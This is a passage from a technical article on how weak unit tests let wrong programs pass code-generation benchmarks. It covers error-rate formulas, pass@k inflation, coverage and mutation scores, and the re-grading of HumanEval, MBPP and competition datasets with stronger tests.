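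Benchmark creators choose tests by hand or generate them with a program rather than sampling randomly from real use, so the 3/*m* bound doesn't apply to the inputs that users will supply. For example, if someone uses `largest` on the running total of a bank account that only receives deposits, the last number is always the largest and the function fails every time, although it fails on only a fifth of random lists of five numbers.

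The bound can also undervalue good tests, because it doesn't account for how well they were chosen. The single list `[1, 2, 3]` is sure to expose the fault in `largest`, whereas 20 random lists of five elements still have a 1% chance of missing it. An author who thinks about the ends of lists, negative numbers and empty inputs may therefore do better with eight tests than a random generator does with hundreds.

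A program with a low failure rate can also still be incorrect. A benchmark counts a program as wrong if it fails on one input in a million, and no finite *m* reduces the bound to zero.

### How grading errors change a pass rate

A benchmark reports the share of programs that pass, which includes false passes and leaves out false rejections. Let *p* be the share of a model's programs that are truly correct, *a* the share of correct programs that the test suite accepts, and *f* the false-pass rate. (The earlier formula for the wrong share of passes used *q* for *p* and 1 − *r* for *a*.) Correct programs that pass make up *p* · *a* of all programs, and wrong programs that pass make up (1 − *p*) · *f*, so

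$$\text{measured pass rate} = p\,a + (1-p)\,f$$

If 70% of a model's programs are correct, different test suites could give these results:

| Correct programs accepted (*a*) | False-pass rate (*f*) | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.715 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.68 |

In the last row the measured rate is too low, because the suite rejects more correct programs than it accepts wrong ones. The two errors can cancel out. With *a* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.117, the measured rate is 0.70, the same as the true rate, but 5% of the passing programs are wrong.

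Adding tests can lower both *f* and *a*. *ACES* (2026) defines the corresponding pair of numbers for a single test as the chance that a correct program passes it and the chance that a wrong program does. A test is informative if correct programs are more likely to pass it and misleading if wrong programs are, which can happen when the test's expected output is wrong. *ACES* assumes that a program's results on different tests are independent, given whether the program is correct. Under that assumption, 20 tests that each accept 99% of correct programs together accept only 82% of them. The assumption is doubtful for wrong programs, because one that has passed ten tests probably has a fault that fewer inputs trigger and is more likely to pass the eleventh.

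Anyone who knows *a* and *f* can solve the formula for the true share:

$$p = \frac{\text{measured pass rate} - f}{a - f}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to language models that judge answers, and estimates the two error rates from a sample with known labels. For code, researchers could estimate these rates by checking a sample of programs by hand. The result is sensitive to the estimate of *f*. In the first row of the table, an estimate of 0.20 instead of 0.30 would give a true share of 0.74 instead of 0.70. The sample would have to include programs from each model, because *f* can differ between models.

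Differences in *f* can put models in the wrong order. If *a* and *f* are the same for two models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by *a* − *f*. Weak tests then make the gap smaller but leave the better model ahead, as long as *a* is larger than *f*. In the next example the test suite accepts all correct programs, but the models have different false-pass rates:

| | Truly correct | False-pass rate | Measured pass rate |
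|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

Model A appears to be 8 points ahead but is actually 5 points behind. This could happen if most of A's errors come from missing unusual cases, while B makes cruder mistakes that almost any test catches. The bias can also go the other way. In the sample from Tambon and colleagues, the strongest of three models had the largest share of errors from missing unusual cases, so weak tests might exaggerate such a model's lead.

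### More attempts, more false passes

With pass@k, each extra attempt is another chance of a false pass. Suppose a model never solves a certain task, so its true pass@k is always 0, but each program it writes has a 2% chance of passing the tests anyway. The chance that at least one of *k* programs passes is then 1 − 0.98ᵏ, which is 0.02 for one attempt, 0.18 for ten and 0.87 for 100.

False passes that barely affect pass@1 can greatly inflate pass@*k* when *k* is large. A hypothetical benchmark could consist of this task and an easy one, on which 60% of the model's programs are correct and 1% are false passes. Its average pass@1 would be 0.315, close to the true 0.30, but its average pass@100 would be about 0.93 instead of the true 0.50.

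The same problem arises when someone chooses a program by having a model write them until one passes the tests. Littlewood and Wright noticed a version of it in reactor software. If engineers repeat the same 4,603-demand test on a system without repairing anything, the system will eventually pass, whatever its true failure rate. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, warns that unit tests are less comprehensive than proof checkers and that errors in the tests matter for repeated sampling.

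On a single task, extra attempts raise the chance of finding a program that passes the tests, but not the chance that this program is correct. If 6% of a model's programs are correct and pass, and 2% are wrong and pass, the first program to pass has a 75% chance of being correct, however many attempts it takes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on accuracy for several models. They generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task, selected those that passed the original tests, and checked them with the larger test suites of HumanEval+. The passing programs of weaker models were wrong more often. For some of these models, even unlimited attempts would not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. The researchers counted programs that passed HumanEval+ as correct, so the true limits may be lower.

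Stroebl and colleagues report the share of passing programs that are wrong. This share is higher for a weaker model even if its wrong programs pass at the same rate as a stronger model's, because more of its programs are wrong. So their measurements don't require their speculation that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests.

A second experiment gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false pass a penalty between 0 and 8. When the penalty was above zero, the best number of attempts was often below ten even if computing was free, and for a weak model and a high penalty it could be zero. Models usually solve easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mainly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) accounts for this by first measuring the checker's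 errors, then choosing how many programs to generate and how far to trust the checker.

Showing a model its test results so that it can revise the program has a similar limit. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) splits a program's correctness into a part that running tests can reveal and a part that depends on what the task's author meant. If the task description is ambiguous, the second part remains unknown however many tests are run.

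### Coverage and mutation score

The false-pass rate is usually unknown, so researchers often judge a test suite by measures that don't require a collection of wrong programs. One such measure is coverage, which is how much of a program the tests run. Statement coverage is the share of statements the tests execute. Branch coverage is the share of branches, such as the two outcomes of an `if`, that the program takes during testing.

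The two passing examples for `largest` reach full branch coverage. On `[3, 9, 4]`, 9 is greater than 3, so the function updates its maximum. On `[7, 2, 5]`, 2 is not greater than 7, so it leaves the maximum alone. The loop starts and ends normally both times. Yet the function never reads the last element of either list. Coverage can't reveal a missing step, because there is no code for the tests to execute. For the same reason, a program with no code for empty lists can reach 100% coverage without being tested on one. Goodenough and Gerhart showed with examples that even running every path through a program is usually not enough to make tests reliable.

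Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects deliberate faults. A tool makes small changes to a correct program, and each changed copy is a mutant. The test suite kills a mutant if at least one test gives a different output from the original. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, excluding equivalent mutants, whose output never differs from the original's. The table shows the results of running five mutants on the same two lists. The original program is a corrected `largest`, whose loop reads the last element.

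| Change | Result for `[3, 9, 4]` | Result for `[7, 2, 5]` | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `<` | 3 | 2 | killed |
| The loop starts at index 2 | 4 | 7 | killed |
| `best` starts at 0 | 9 | 5 | killed |
| The loop skips the last element | 9 | 7 | survives |
| `>` becomes `>=` | 9 | 7 | equivalent |

The suite kills three of the four mutants that count, a score of 75%, and the survivor is the original bug. Adding `[1, 2, 3]` kills it and raises the score to 100%. The share of mutants that survive is the false-pass rate for a set of artificial wrong programs. It estimates a model's false-pass rate well only if the model's mistakes resemble the mutants. Even with a perfect score, this suite would pass a function that fails only on lists longer than ten.

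Inozemtseva and Holmes found in 2014 that coverage was a poor guide to how many mutants a suite kills when they compared suites with the same number of tests. In 2018, Papadakis and colleagues reported something similar for mutation scores and real bugs. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated both analyses with tests written by language models. The study used 318 methods from 17 open-source Java projects, each in a version with a real bug and a repaired version. Eleven models wrote 101,123 tests, and two of the models were run both with and without a reasoning mode. A suite counted as catching a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the repaired version and failed on the buggy one.

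When the models had seen the repaired code, those whose tests had higher average branch coverage also caught more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. The correlation was the same for the raw mutation score, which counts all mutants of a method. Both correlations remained fairly strong, at 0.68 or more, when every suite had the same number of tests. Statement coverage correlated less strongly with bugs caught, at 0.62, and the number of tests correlated at around 0.4, which was not statistically significant. These comparisons rest on only 13 data points, one for each model and mode.

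Within the tests of a single model, the correlations were weak, and those for coverage were typically below 0.2. Zhao and colleagues computed them from averages over random groups of 100 methods, which correlate about as strongly as the values for individual methods. Tests were therefore hardly more likely to catch the bug in a method with high coverage than in other methods. A benchmark with high average coverage can still include test suites that accept wrong programs. ClassEval, a benchmark in which models write whole Python classes, has an average branch coverage of 98.2% according to Paul and colleagues, but that average doesn't show which of its tasks have weak tests.

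When the models saw the buggy code instead, coverage was a poor guide even for comparing models. One bug made a Java method report that two texts with the same characters were different if they were stored as different types. A model given this code wrote a test that required the wrong answer. Such a test runs the faulty line and adds to coverage, but it passes on the buggy program and fails on the repaired one. Mutation testing doesn't help, because it uses only tests that pass on the code, which excludes any test that exposes the bug.

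## Function benchmarks graded again with stronger tests

The simplest way to find false passes in a benchmark is to run a model's programs on the original test suite, then run the same programs on a stronger one. Because the programs are the same, any difference between the two scores comes from the tests.

If the stronger suite includes every original test and accepts every correct program, any program that passes the original suite but fails the stronger one is a false pass. The drop in the pass rate is then the share of all graded programs that the new tests revealed as false passes. The true share may be higher, because the new tests can miss faults too.

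In 2021, Google researchers regraded model-written solutions to 50 MBPP problems with stronger tests. In 2023, Liu and colleagues did the same for all 164 HumanEval tasks using EvalPlus, a tool that generates test inputs automatically. They called the enlarged benchmark HumanEval+.

### How EvalPlus makes new tests

For each task, EvalPlus shows ChatGPT the reference solution and a few existing test inputs, then asks for inputs that are difficult, complex or at the edge of what the task allows. Three such prompts give about 30 seed inputs. ChatGPT can produce inputs that meet a required condition, such as being a palindrome, but using it to write hundreds for every task was too slow and expensive.

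A second step therefore alters the seeds automatically. It picks a random input from the pool, changes it slightly and, if the result is valid, adds it to the pool, so changes can build up over many rounds. Liu and colleagues call this type-aware mutation because the change depends on the type of data. The step raises or lowers a number by 1, and it removes, repeats or replaces part of a string. In a list, it removes or repeats an item, or inserts an altered copy of one. This differs from the mutation testing described in the last section, which alters programs rather than inputs. With an hour per task, the step produced roughly 1,000 more inputs.

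The constructed function `largest`, whose loop never reads the last element, shows how this can expose a fault. It passes on the seed `[3, 9, 4]`, but small changes to that list are enough to make it fail:

| Change to `[3, 9, 4]` | New input | `largest` returns | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 becomes 5 | `[3, 9, 5]` | 9 | 9 |
| 9 disappears | `[3, 4]` | 3 | 4 |
| an altered copy of 9 joins the end | `[3, 9, 4, 10]` | 9 | 10 |

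The `max_element` program that starts its maximum at 0 is harder to catch by mutation, since it fails only when every number is negative. Changing numbers by 1 at a time would take a long time to turn `[3, 9, 4]` into such a list, so the test suite depends on ChatGPT suggesting a list of negative numbers as a seed. Mutation also reuses pieces of earlier inputs, which could copy the 8 in task 58 from one list to the other.

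Automatic changes can produce inputs that make no sense for the task, such as a request for the first −3 prime numbers. For 83 of the 164 tasks, the researchers hand-wrote contracts, which are assertions such as `assert n > 0` that an input must satisfy. EvalPlus discards any input that breaks them.

EvalPlus gets the expected output for each remaining input by running the reference solution, then compares it with the output of the model's program. This only works if the reference is right, and more than a tenth of HumanEval's reference solutions had defects, so Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested the full set. Outputs have to match exactly, except that decimal numbers may differ by a small margin. HumanEval+ also replaced HumanEval's default limit of three seconds for a whole test suite with a limit for each test of four times as long as the reference solution needed, or 200 milliseconds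 if that was longer.

The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764.1. The 9.6 includes four tasks that compare the program with the reference on a hundred or so random inputs, and without those random inputs the average is 7.3. The new tests are spread unevenly, with more than 980 for half the tasks but only 12 for at least one.

### How far the scores fell

Liu and colleagues graded 26 models. For most of them, they generated 200 programs per task at each of four temperature settings and one more by greedy decoding. Temperature controls how random the output is, and in greedy decoding the model always takes the most likely next token. They used only greedy decoding for GPT-4 to save money and time.

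Each model wrote one program per task, so each percentage corresponds to a whole number of the 164 tasks. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, or from 145 tasks to 125, so 20 of its programs passed the old tests but failed the new ones. The table gives these counts for six models, along with two shares calculated from them. For both shares, a program counts as wrong if it fails HumanEval+.

| Model | Passed original tests | Passed HumanEval+ | Wrong share of passes | False-pass rate of original tests |
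|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 (88.4%) | 125 (76.2%) | 13.8% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 120 (73.2%) | 104 (63.4%) | 13.3% | 27% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 120 (73.2%) | 106 (64.6%) | 11.7% | 24% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 117 (71.3%) | 110 (67.1%) | 6.0% | 13% |
| CodeGen-16B | 54 (32.9%) | 44 (26.8%) | 18.5% | 8% |
| InCoder-6.7B | 26 (15.9%) | 20 (12.2%) | 23.1% | 4% |

The false-pass rate falls steadily down the table, while the wrong share of passes is highest for the two weakest models. The original tests missed 20 of GPT-4's 39 wrong programs but only 6 of InCoder's 144. This fits the idea that a stronger model's mistakes appear on fewer inputs, although the models also failed different tasks. InCoder still has a larger wrong share of passes than GPT-4 because it wrote so few correct programs.

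According to the abstract, HumanEval+ reduces scores by up to 19.3–28.9%, measured relative to the original scores rather than in percentage points. The 19.3% is for one randomly sampled program per task, and the 28.9% is for 100 programs per task. No score falls by more than 12.2 percentage points, which is GPT-4's drop. With greedy decoding, the largest relative reduction is InCoder's 23.1%, from 26 tasks passed to 20, or 3.7 percentage points. If the new tests are right, the relative reduction in pass@1 equals the share of programs passing the original tests that are wrong.

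The main text gives GPT-4's reduction as 13.1% instead of 13.8%. The lower figure matches an example in EvalPlus's documentation in which 126 programs pass instead of 125, so it probably comes from another version of the tests or another run.

Under the stronger tests, weaker models lost more points when they were allowed more attempts, because each attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass the original tests. CodeGen-16B lost 5.0 points at pass@1 and 10.1 at pass@100. ChatGPT's loss shrank from 6.9 points to 2.9, presumably because its 100 attempts usually included a correct program.

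### When the order of the models changes

ChatGPT solved three more tasks than Phind-CodeLlama, an open model with 34 billion parameters, on the original tests but six fewer on HumanEval+. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 16 of ChatGPT's failed the new ones, compared with seven of Phind-CodeLlama's. ChatGPT's lead had come from a higher false-pass rate, as in the two-model example in the last section. WizardCoder-CodeLlama, another open model of the same size, tied with ChatGPT on the original tests and led it by two tasks on HumanEval+.

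These reversals are weaker evidence than they look. If both models were equally prone to false passes, 23 false passes would split 16 to 7 or more unevenly about 9% of the time. The final lead of six tasks is also small, since the difference in scores between two equally good models that disagree on 30 tasks has a standard deviation of about 5.5 tasks. Eval-Arena is a project that compares models pair by pair. Its documentation, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, warns that popular benchmarks are noisier than many papers assume and notes that HumanEval+ has only 164 tasks.

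The reversal doesn't appear in the results from random sampling, which average over 200 programs per task. Phind-CodeLlama already led ChatGPT on the original tests, by 71.6% to 69.4%, and the new tests widened its lead to 67.0% against 62.5%. WizardCoder-CodeLlama trailed ChatGPT on both sets of tests. The comparison somewhat favours the open models, because their scores come from the best of four temperatures and ChatGPT's from only one.

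Liu and colleagues report two more reversals among weak models. SantaCoder moved from two tasks behind InCoder-6.7B to one ahead, and Vicuna-7B from one behind the smaller InCoder to one ahead. These margins are small, but the study does establish that weak tests inflate some models' scores more than others'. ChatGPT and Phind-CodeLlama had almost the same starting score, but ChatGPT lost more than twice as many tasks under the stronger tests, so a lead of a few points on the original HumanEval was little evidence that a model was better.

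### Sixteen tests instead of 764

HumanEval+ has about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval, but a few tests per task account for most of the drop in scores. Liu and colleagues showed this in the same paper by keeping the original tests and adding only as many new ones as they needed to meet a given set of requirements. Their algorithm repeatedly chose the test that met the most remaining requirements.

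They tried three kinds of requirement: to take every branch of the reference solution that the full suite takes, to kill every mutant that the full suite kills, and to reject every wrong program by other models that the full suite rejects. The programs of the model under evaluation played no part in choosing its tests. Here are the results for GPT-4:

| Basis for choosing tests | Average tests per task | GPT-4's score | Extra programs rejected |
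|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests only | 9.6 | 88.4% | – |
| Branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% | 4 |
| Killed mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% | 9 |
| Known wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% | 16 |
| All three | 16.1 | 78.0% | 17 |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% | 20 |

About four well-chosen tests per task caught 16 of the 20 programs. Increasing the number of tests per task from 16 to 764 caught only three more programs. Choosing tests for coverage worked least well. For nine of the 19 models in this experiment, those tests rejected no program that the original tests had accepted.

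So once there is a large pool of tests, which ones are chosen matters far more than how many. But someone has to create that pool, and the best way of choosing also needs a collection of wrong programs, which can go out of date. The suite of about 16 tests gave the same score as the full one for several weaker models, such as StarCoder and CodeGen-6B, but for GPT-4, the strongest, it missed three wrong programs that the full suite caught. Three programs are thin evidence, but a suite tuned to older models' mistakes could well miss more of a newer model's.

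Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, reached a similar conclusion about the number and choice of tests when models write the tests themselves. Doubling the number of tests barely helped, but giving the test writer the full specification raised the share of programs that were correct after repair by 38 percentage points.

The version with 16.1 tests per task is available as HumanEval+ Mini. It saves less time than its size suggests, because the grader normally stops at the first test a program fails. EvalPlus reports a gain of a little over 23%. The full suite can grade 200 programs for each task in two to ten minutes on a machine with enough processors, so there is little reason to drop the other tests unless computing time is very limited.

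### MBPP+

EvalPlus later did the same for MBPP, whose three assertions per task left even more room for false passes. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of code revision in dialogue, uses both enlarged test suites and reports an average of 105 tests per task for MBPP+ and 784 for the version of HumanEval+ it used.

MBPP needed more repair than HumanEval. The first version of MBPP+ had 399 tasks from the hand-checked part of the dataset. The developers then found that some of the original assertions were wrong and removed the affected tasks, leaving 378. They also improved how the benchmark determines expected outputs. According to EvalPlus, these corrections alone raise a model's score by about four points on both the original and the strengthened tests. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, and a four-point gap between two published MBPP+ scores might exist only because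 one paper used the older version.

### The gap for models of 2025 and 2026

The technical report for IQuest-Coder-V1, a family of open code models, has original and strengthened scores for 29 models, most of them from 2025. These are some of the results in *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026), in per cent:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 96.8 | 83.9 |
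| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 98.2 | 92.7 | 97.4 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0 | 90.0 | 92.6 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0 | 94.5 | 71.2 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.9 | 88.4 | 93.4 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 87.2 | 81.7 | 84.7 | 72.2 |

On HumanEval, scores on the original and stronger tests differed by 3 to 8 points for all 29 models, compared with 12.2 points for GPT-4 in 2023. On MBPP, the gap was still 10 to 20 points for every model except Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini passed every original HumanEval test, so its low MBPP scores are hard to believe. Something other than programming ability, such as the format of its answers, may have lowered them.

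The gap on HumanEval has narrowed because models now write fewer wrong programs, not because the original tests catch a larger share of them. Claude Opus 4.5 failed HumanEval+ on 11 tasks, and the original tests had accepted nine of those programs (82%), compared with 51% for GPT-4. Gemini 3 Pro passed the original tests on all 164 tasks but failed HumanEval+ on nine.

It is harder to tell how much of the higher score on HumanEval+ comes from better programming. HumanEval+ has the same 164 task descriptions as HumanEval, and they have been public since 2021. A model that has memorised a correct solution passes both test suites, as does a model that worked it out. EvalPlus warns on its leaderboard that training on closely related data can affect the results. Uniyal, Singh and colleagues report in *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language* that the exact wording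 of MBPP tasks occurs in training datasets. Distinguishing skill from memorisation would require new tasks, since re-grading can't do it.

Memorisation seems to be an incomplete explanation, because MBPP's tasks are just as old and public, yet the gap there has stayed wide. A model could still have memorised short solutions that pass the three original assertions and fail on other inputs. But MBPP's tests also fit its task descriptions poorly, as Uniyal and colleagues point out, so some programs that MBPP+ rejects may follow a reasonable reading of a vague task.

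GPT-5.1's results raise the same doubt. It scored eight points higher than Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a much smaller and older model, on the original MBPP tests, but was level with it on MBPP+. The two models seem unlikely to be equally good at writing simple Python functions. Sharifloo and colleagues saw something similar on a harder benchmark, where Llama-3.3-70B passed some tasks that stronger models failed. Llama followed the wording literally, while the stronger models added sensible assumptions that the tests did not allow.

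The drops on HumanEval+ are also suspiciously regular. Nine of the 29 models lost exactly 5.5 points, or nine tasks, and they range from small models that passed 81% of the original tests to Gemini 3 Pro, which passed 100%. If they all lost the same nine tasks, the cause could be a mistake most models share or tests that require something the task descriptions don't state. The published totals don't show which tasks each model lost.

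The original HumanEval can hardly rank current models any more. *SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 162 of its tasks, and all scored between 96.3% and 100%, a difference of six tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 98.1% there and 93.9% in the IQuest report, so a change of set-up can shift a model's score by more than the gap between first and last place in *SEAL*. In the comparison by Sharifloo and colleagues, all six models solved the same 113 of the 164 HumanEval tasks and all failed another one, so only the remaining 50 could affect their ranking.

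*SEAL* also re-grades programs in a different way, again keeping them fixed but using a language model to compare them in pairs. On task 92, which checks whether its arguments are whole numbers, the comparisons covered details such as whether a program rejects `3.0`. This can separate programs that pass the same tests. However, the evaluation measured how well the quick version of the method agreed with the same model's comparison of all pairs, and neither version establishes which programs are correct.

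### Limits of re-grading

Re-grading gives a true minimum for false passes only if the new tests reject no correct program. Every expected output in HumanEval+ comes from a reference solution, and an error in that solution makes correct programs look like false passes. Rewriting the HumanEval solutions reduced this risk but could not remove it, and the later corrections to MBPP+ show how easily such errors go unnoticed. If five of the 20 rejected GPT-4 programs were correct, the share of GPT-4's passes that were wrong would be 10% instead of 14%.

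The stricter time limit can have the same effect. A program that returns the right answer but takes more than four times as long as the reference may fail HumanEval+, even though most descriptions include no speed requirement. The result can also depend on the machine. EvalPlus advises users not to run other work during grading, and its default minimum time limit is now one second, up from 200 milliseconds.

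Most of the new inputs are altered copies of about 30 seeds, so they also aren't a sample of what users would enter. A fall of 12 points therefore doesn't mean users would see 12% more wrong answers.

HumanEval+ is more forgiving than real use because its contracts exclude invalid inputs, which users sometimes type by mistake. Haeri and Ghelichi asked Claude Opus 4.8 for a function that turns a text such as "3-7" into the list of numbers from 3 to 7. It handled normal and even reversed ranges, but crashed with an obscure message on "1-2-3". They wrote their own tasks partly because missing checks of this kind rarely come up in HumanEval+.

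Some wrong programs also pass HumanEval+, and the comparison doesn't count them. A thousand variations on 30 seed inputs can all miss the same case. ChatGPT suggested the seeds after reading the reference solution, so it may have concentrated on cases that appear in the solution. It may also overlook the same cases when it suggests inputs as when it writes programs. The last 750 tests per task caught only three more GPT-4 programs, which suggests that more inputs of the same kind would find little, but this isn't evidence about inputs that neither ChatGPT nor the mutation step would produce. If all 20 rejections were right, at least 20 of GPT-4's 145 passing programs were wrong, but the number of wrong programs among the other 125 can't be determined by re-grading.

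## Competition programs that passed, checked by hand and by full judge tests

Re-grading starts with all the programs a model wrote, while a second design independently checks only those that passed. Either a person reads the code or a contest site runs its full set of tests. This directly measures the share of passing programs that are wrong, but it can't measure the false-pass rate (the share of wrong programs that pass) because it leaves out the wrong programs that failed.

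Most of this evidence comes from programming competitions. A contestant's program reads its input as text, prints an answer, and must stay within time and memory limits. The problem statement includes a worked example or two, which serve the same purpose as docstring examples. The site grades the program on hidden tests.

### Fifty solutions per dataset, read by hand

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, introduced a system that wrote competition programs, along with CodeContests, a dataset for training and testing it. The dataset's evaluation problems come from Codeforces. To find out how far they could trust the dataset's tests, they audited four sets of problems. From each set, they randomly picked 50 problems for which a one-billion-parameter model had written a passing solution. They read one passing solution per problem and noted whether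 it was wrong or too slow.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Programs generated per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.77 | 200 | 30% | – |
| APPS | 20.99 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, raw | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

HumanEval has no figure for slow programs because most of its tasks have no time limit. The raw version of CodeContests has only the tests the researchers could collect, while the final version adds tests and leaves out problems whose tests were still too weak.

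Each row covers 50 solutions, so 4% means two programs. The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 13% for that figure and 48% to 74% for the raw version. The improvement is therefore real, but its size is uncertain. The shares of wrong programs are more likely to be too low than too high, because people reading the code can miss faults.

The rows are hard to compare because the number of programs per problem differs. A problem could enter the audit as soon as one program passed, so a million attempts let in more problems through a lucky wrong program than 200 attempts do. The gap between HumanEval and APPS could therefore come from the tests, the harder problems in APPS, or its 50 times as many attempts. Li and colleagues note that the same effect raises the share of wrong programs for CodeContests, which still had the lowest share despite the most attempts. The two CodeContests rows are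 easier to compare because they had the same number of attempts, but they don't separate the effect of adding tests from that of removing problems.

The audit also counted problems instead of programs, so a problem with one passing program among a million had the same weight as a problem with thousands. The 30% for HumanEval therefore doesn't mean that 30% of all passing programs were wrong, and it is weak evidence about evaluations with one attempt per task. In the HumanEval+ results above, which used one attempt per task, 6% to 23% of the passing programs were wrong.

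### Programs that are right but too slow

Codeforces doesn't show tests longer than about 400 characters in full, so the CodeContests researchers could collect only short ones. They made more by randomly altering the inputs they had, flipping bits in binary inputs, raising or lowering whole numbers, and swapping or changing characters in strings. They ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output, which became the expected output. They stopped at 200 new tests or ten hours of processor time per problem.

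The 30 solutions also help to screen out inputs that break the problem's rules, since programs often give different outputs for those. The screen is imperfect, because all 30 can give the same output for an illegal input that makes another correct program fail. Li and colleagues also dropped evaluation problems with fewer than five hidden or generated tests. They dropped problems whose tests all had the same expected output as well, since a program that always prints "YES" could have solved some of them.

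These steps removed most of the wrong programs but few of the slow ones. Of the 50 audited solutions, 21 gave right answers but broke the limits on time or memory (42%, which is the 46% minus the 4%). This is probably because the new tests are altered copies of short ones, and changing a number or a letter doesn't make a short input long. A slow method usually shows only on a long input.

An AlphaCode program printed in the paper shows how this can happen. The problem, Backspace, gives two strings of up to 100,000 characters and a time limit of two seconds. The program compares the strings from the end and removes characters one by one from the front of a Python list. After each removal, Python moves all the remaining elements forward by one place. This adds up to about 80,000 moves for a list of 400 elements, which takes almost no time, but about five billion for 100,000 elements. Python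 moves elements in bulk, so the program might still finish in time, but a test of 400 characters could not show whether it does.

The introduction to the paper gives only the 4%. In the paper's main result on CodeContests, the best model solved 34.2% of the test problems with at most ten submissions each, but this figure probably includes some programs that Codeforces would have rejected as too slow. A second evaluation avoided this problem by submitting AlphaCode's programs for ten recent contests to Codeforces, which judged them with its full tests. The system ranked on average within the top 54.3% of participants.

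AlphaCode's results also show that passing the worked examples is weak evidence that a program is correct. Only about 1% of its programs passed them, though that could still leave tens of thousands for a single problem. The models found at least one such program for roughly 90% of problems, but the best model solved only about a third.

### Grading with a contest's full tests

*OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes its 232 problems from China's national olympiad and the International Collegiate Programming Contest, whose organisers publish all their test data. Each problem has an average of 32 tests. The researchers ran correct programs by contestants on the tests and dropped any problem where those programs failed. They also dropped problems that accept several answers, because these need a special checking program that was often unavailable.

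Every model's score fell as more of the tests were used for grading, including the scores of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest models at the time. Adding tests can't raise a score when a program has to pass all of them, but the drop shows that even these models had written programs that passed a small selection of tests and failed the full set.

The full tests also seem to catch slow programs. In C++, o4-mini solved 46.1% of the problems with one attempt, compared with 33.3% in Python, which runs more slowly. The paper attributes this difference to speed, but models may also have seen more good solutions in C++ because most competition programs are written in it.

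For many problems, nobody outside the contest site has the full tests. AtCoder, for example, stopped publishing them for new contests in December 2024. Without the tests, researchers can only submit programs to the site and record its verdicts. Ma and colleagues did this with model-written solutions that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a widely used benchmark of recent competition problems. Those tests come partly from input generators written by language models. They submitted the solutions to LeetCode, a programming practice site, which found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. They don't report how many programs they submitted, so it is unclear how precise these shares are, but the results suggest that LiveCodeBench substantially overstated how many hard problems the models had solved.

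### Tests built like a contest setter's

Contest organizers choose test inputs to catch likely mistakes, and several newer systems use language models to do the same. One of them, AutoCode, combines three kinds of input.

The first kind is a complete list of small inputs. There are only 39 lists of one to three elements that use only the numbers −1, 0 and 1, and they would expose both faulty maximum functions from earlier sections. The loop that stops one element early fails on `[0, 1]`, and the program that starts its maximum at 0 fails on `[-1]`. The second kind is extreme inputs. A hundred thousand values of a billion each add up to 10¹⁴, while an ordinary 32-bit integer in C++ can't hold more than 2,147,483,647. The third kind has a structure that forces an algorithm into its worst case. A simple version of the sorting method quicksort splits a list around its first element. It is fast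 on a shuffled list, but on a sorted one its running time grows with the square of the length. Altering short tests at random, as Li and colleagues did, would rarely produce an input of the second or third kind.

SAGA, a method by Ma and colleagues, generates tests using contestants' submissions. For each problem, a language model reads ten correct solutions and pairs of submissions in which a contestant first got the problem wrong and then right. It writes scripts that generate inputs aimed at the differences, and a correct solution supplies the expected outputs. The researchers compared SAGA with other methods on 270 recent problems, using 50 tests and an average of 41 wrong human submissions per problem.

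| Method | Wrong submissions caught | Problems with every wrong submission caught |
|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus | 71.1% | 15.2% |
| Random inputs, as in LiveCodeBench | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| SAGA, reading only correct solutions | 88.0% | 26.1% |
| SAGA | 90.6% | 32.6% |

EvalPlus, which had exposed many false passes on HumanEval, did worse here than random inputs. On the hard problems, its tests caught every wrong submission only 5.6% of the time. EvalPlus makes small changes to seed inputs, which seems to work much better for short functions than for competition problems. SAGA had an advantage because it was given wrong submissions to the same problems, and these may overlap with the ones used to test it. But the version given only correct solutions still beat the other two methods.

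On 101 AtCoder problems that LiveCodeBench also covers, the models' average score was 9.56% lower, in relative terms, with SAGA's stronger tests than with LiveCodeBench's own. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B also swapped places in the ranking.

### Where a figure of 6.5% came from

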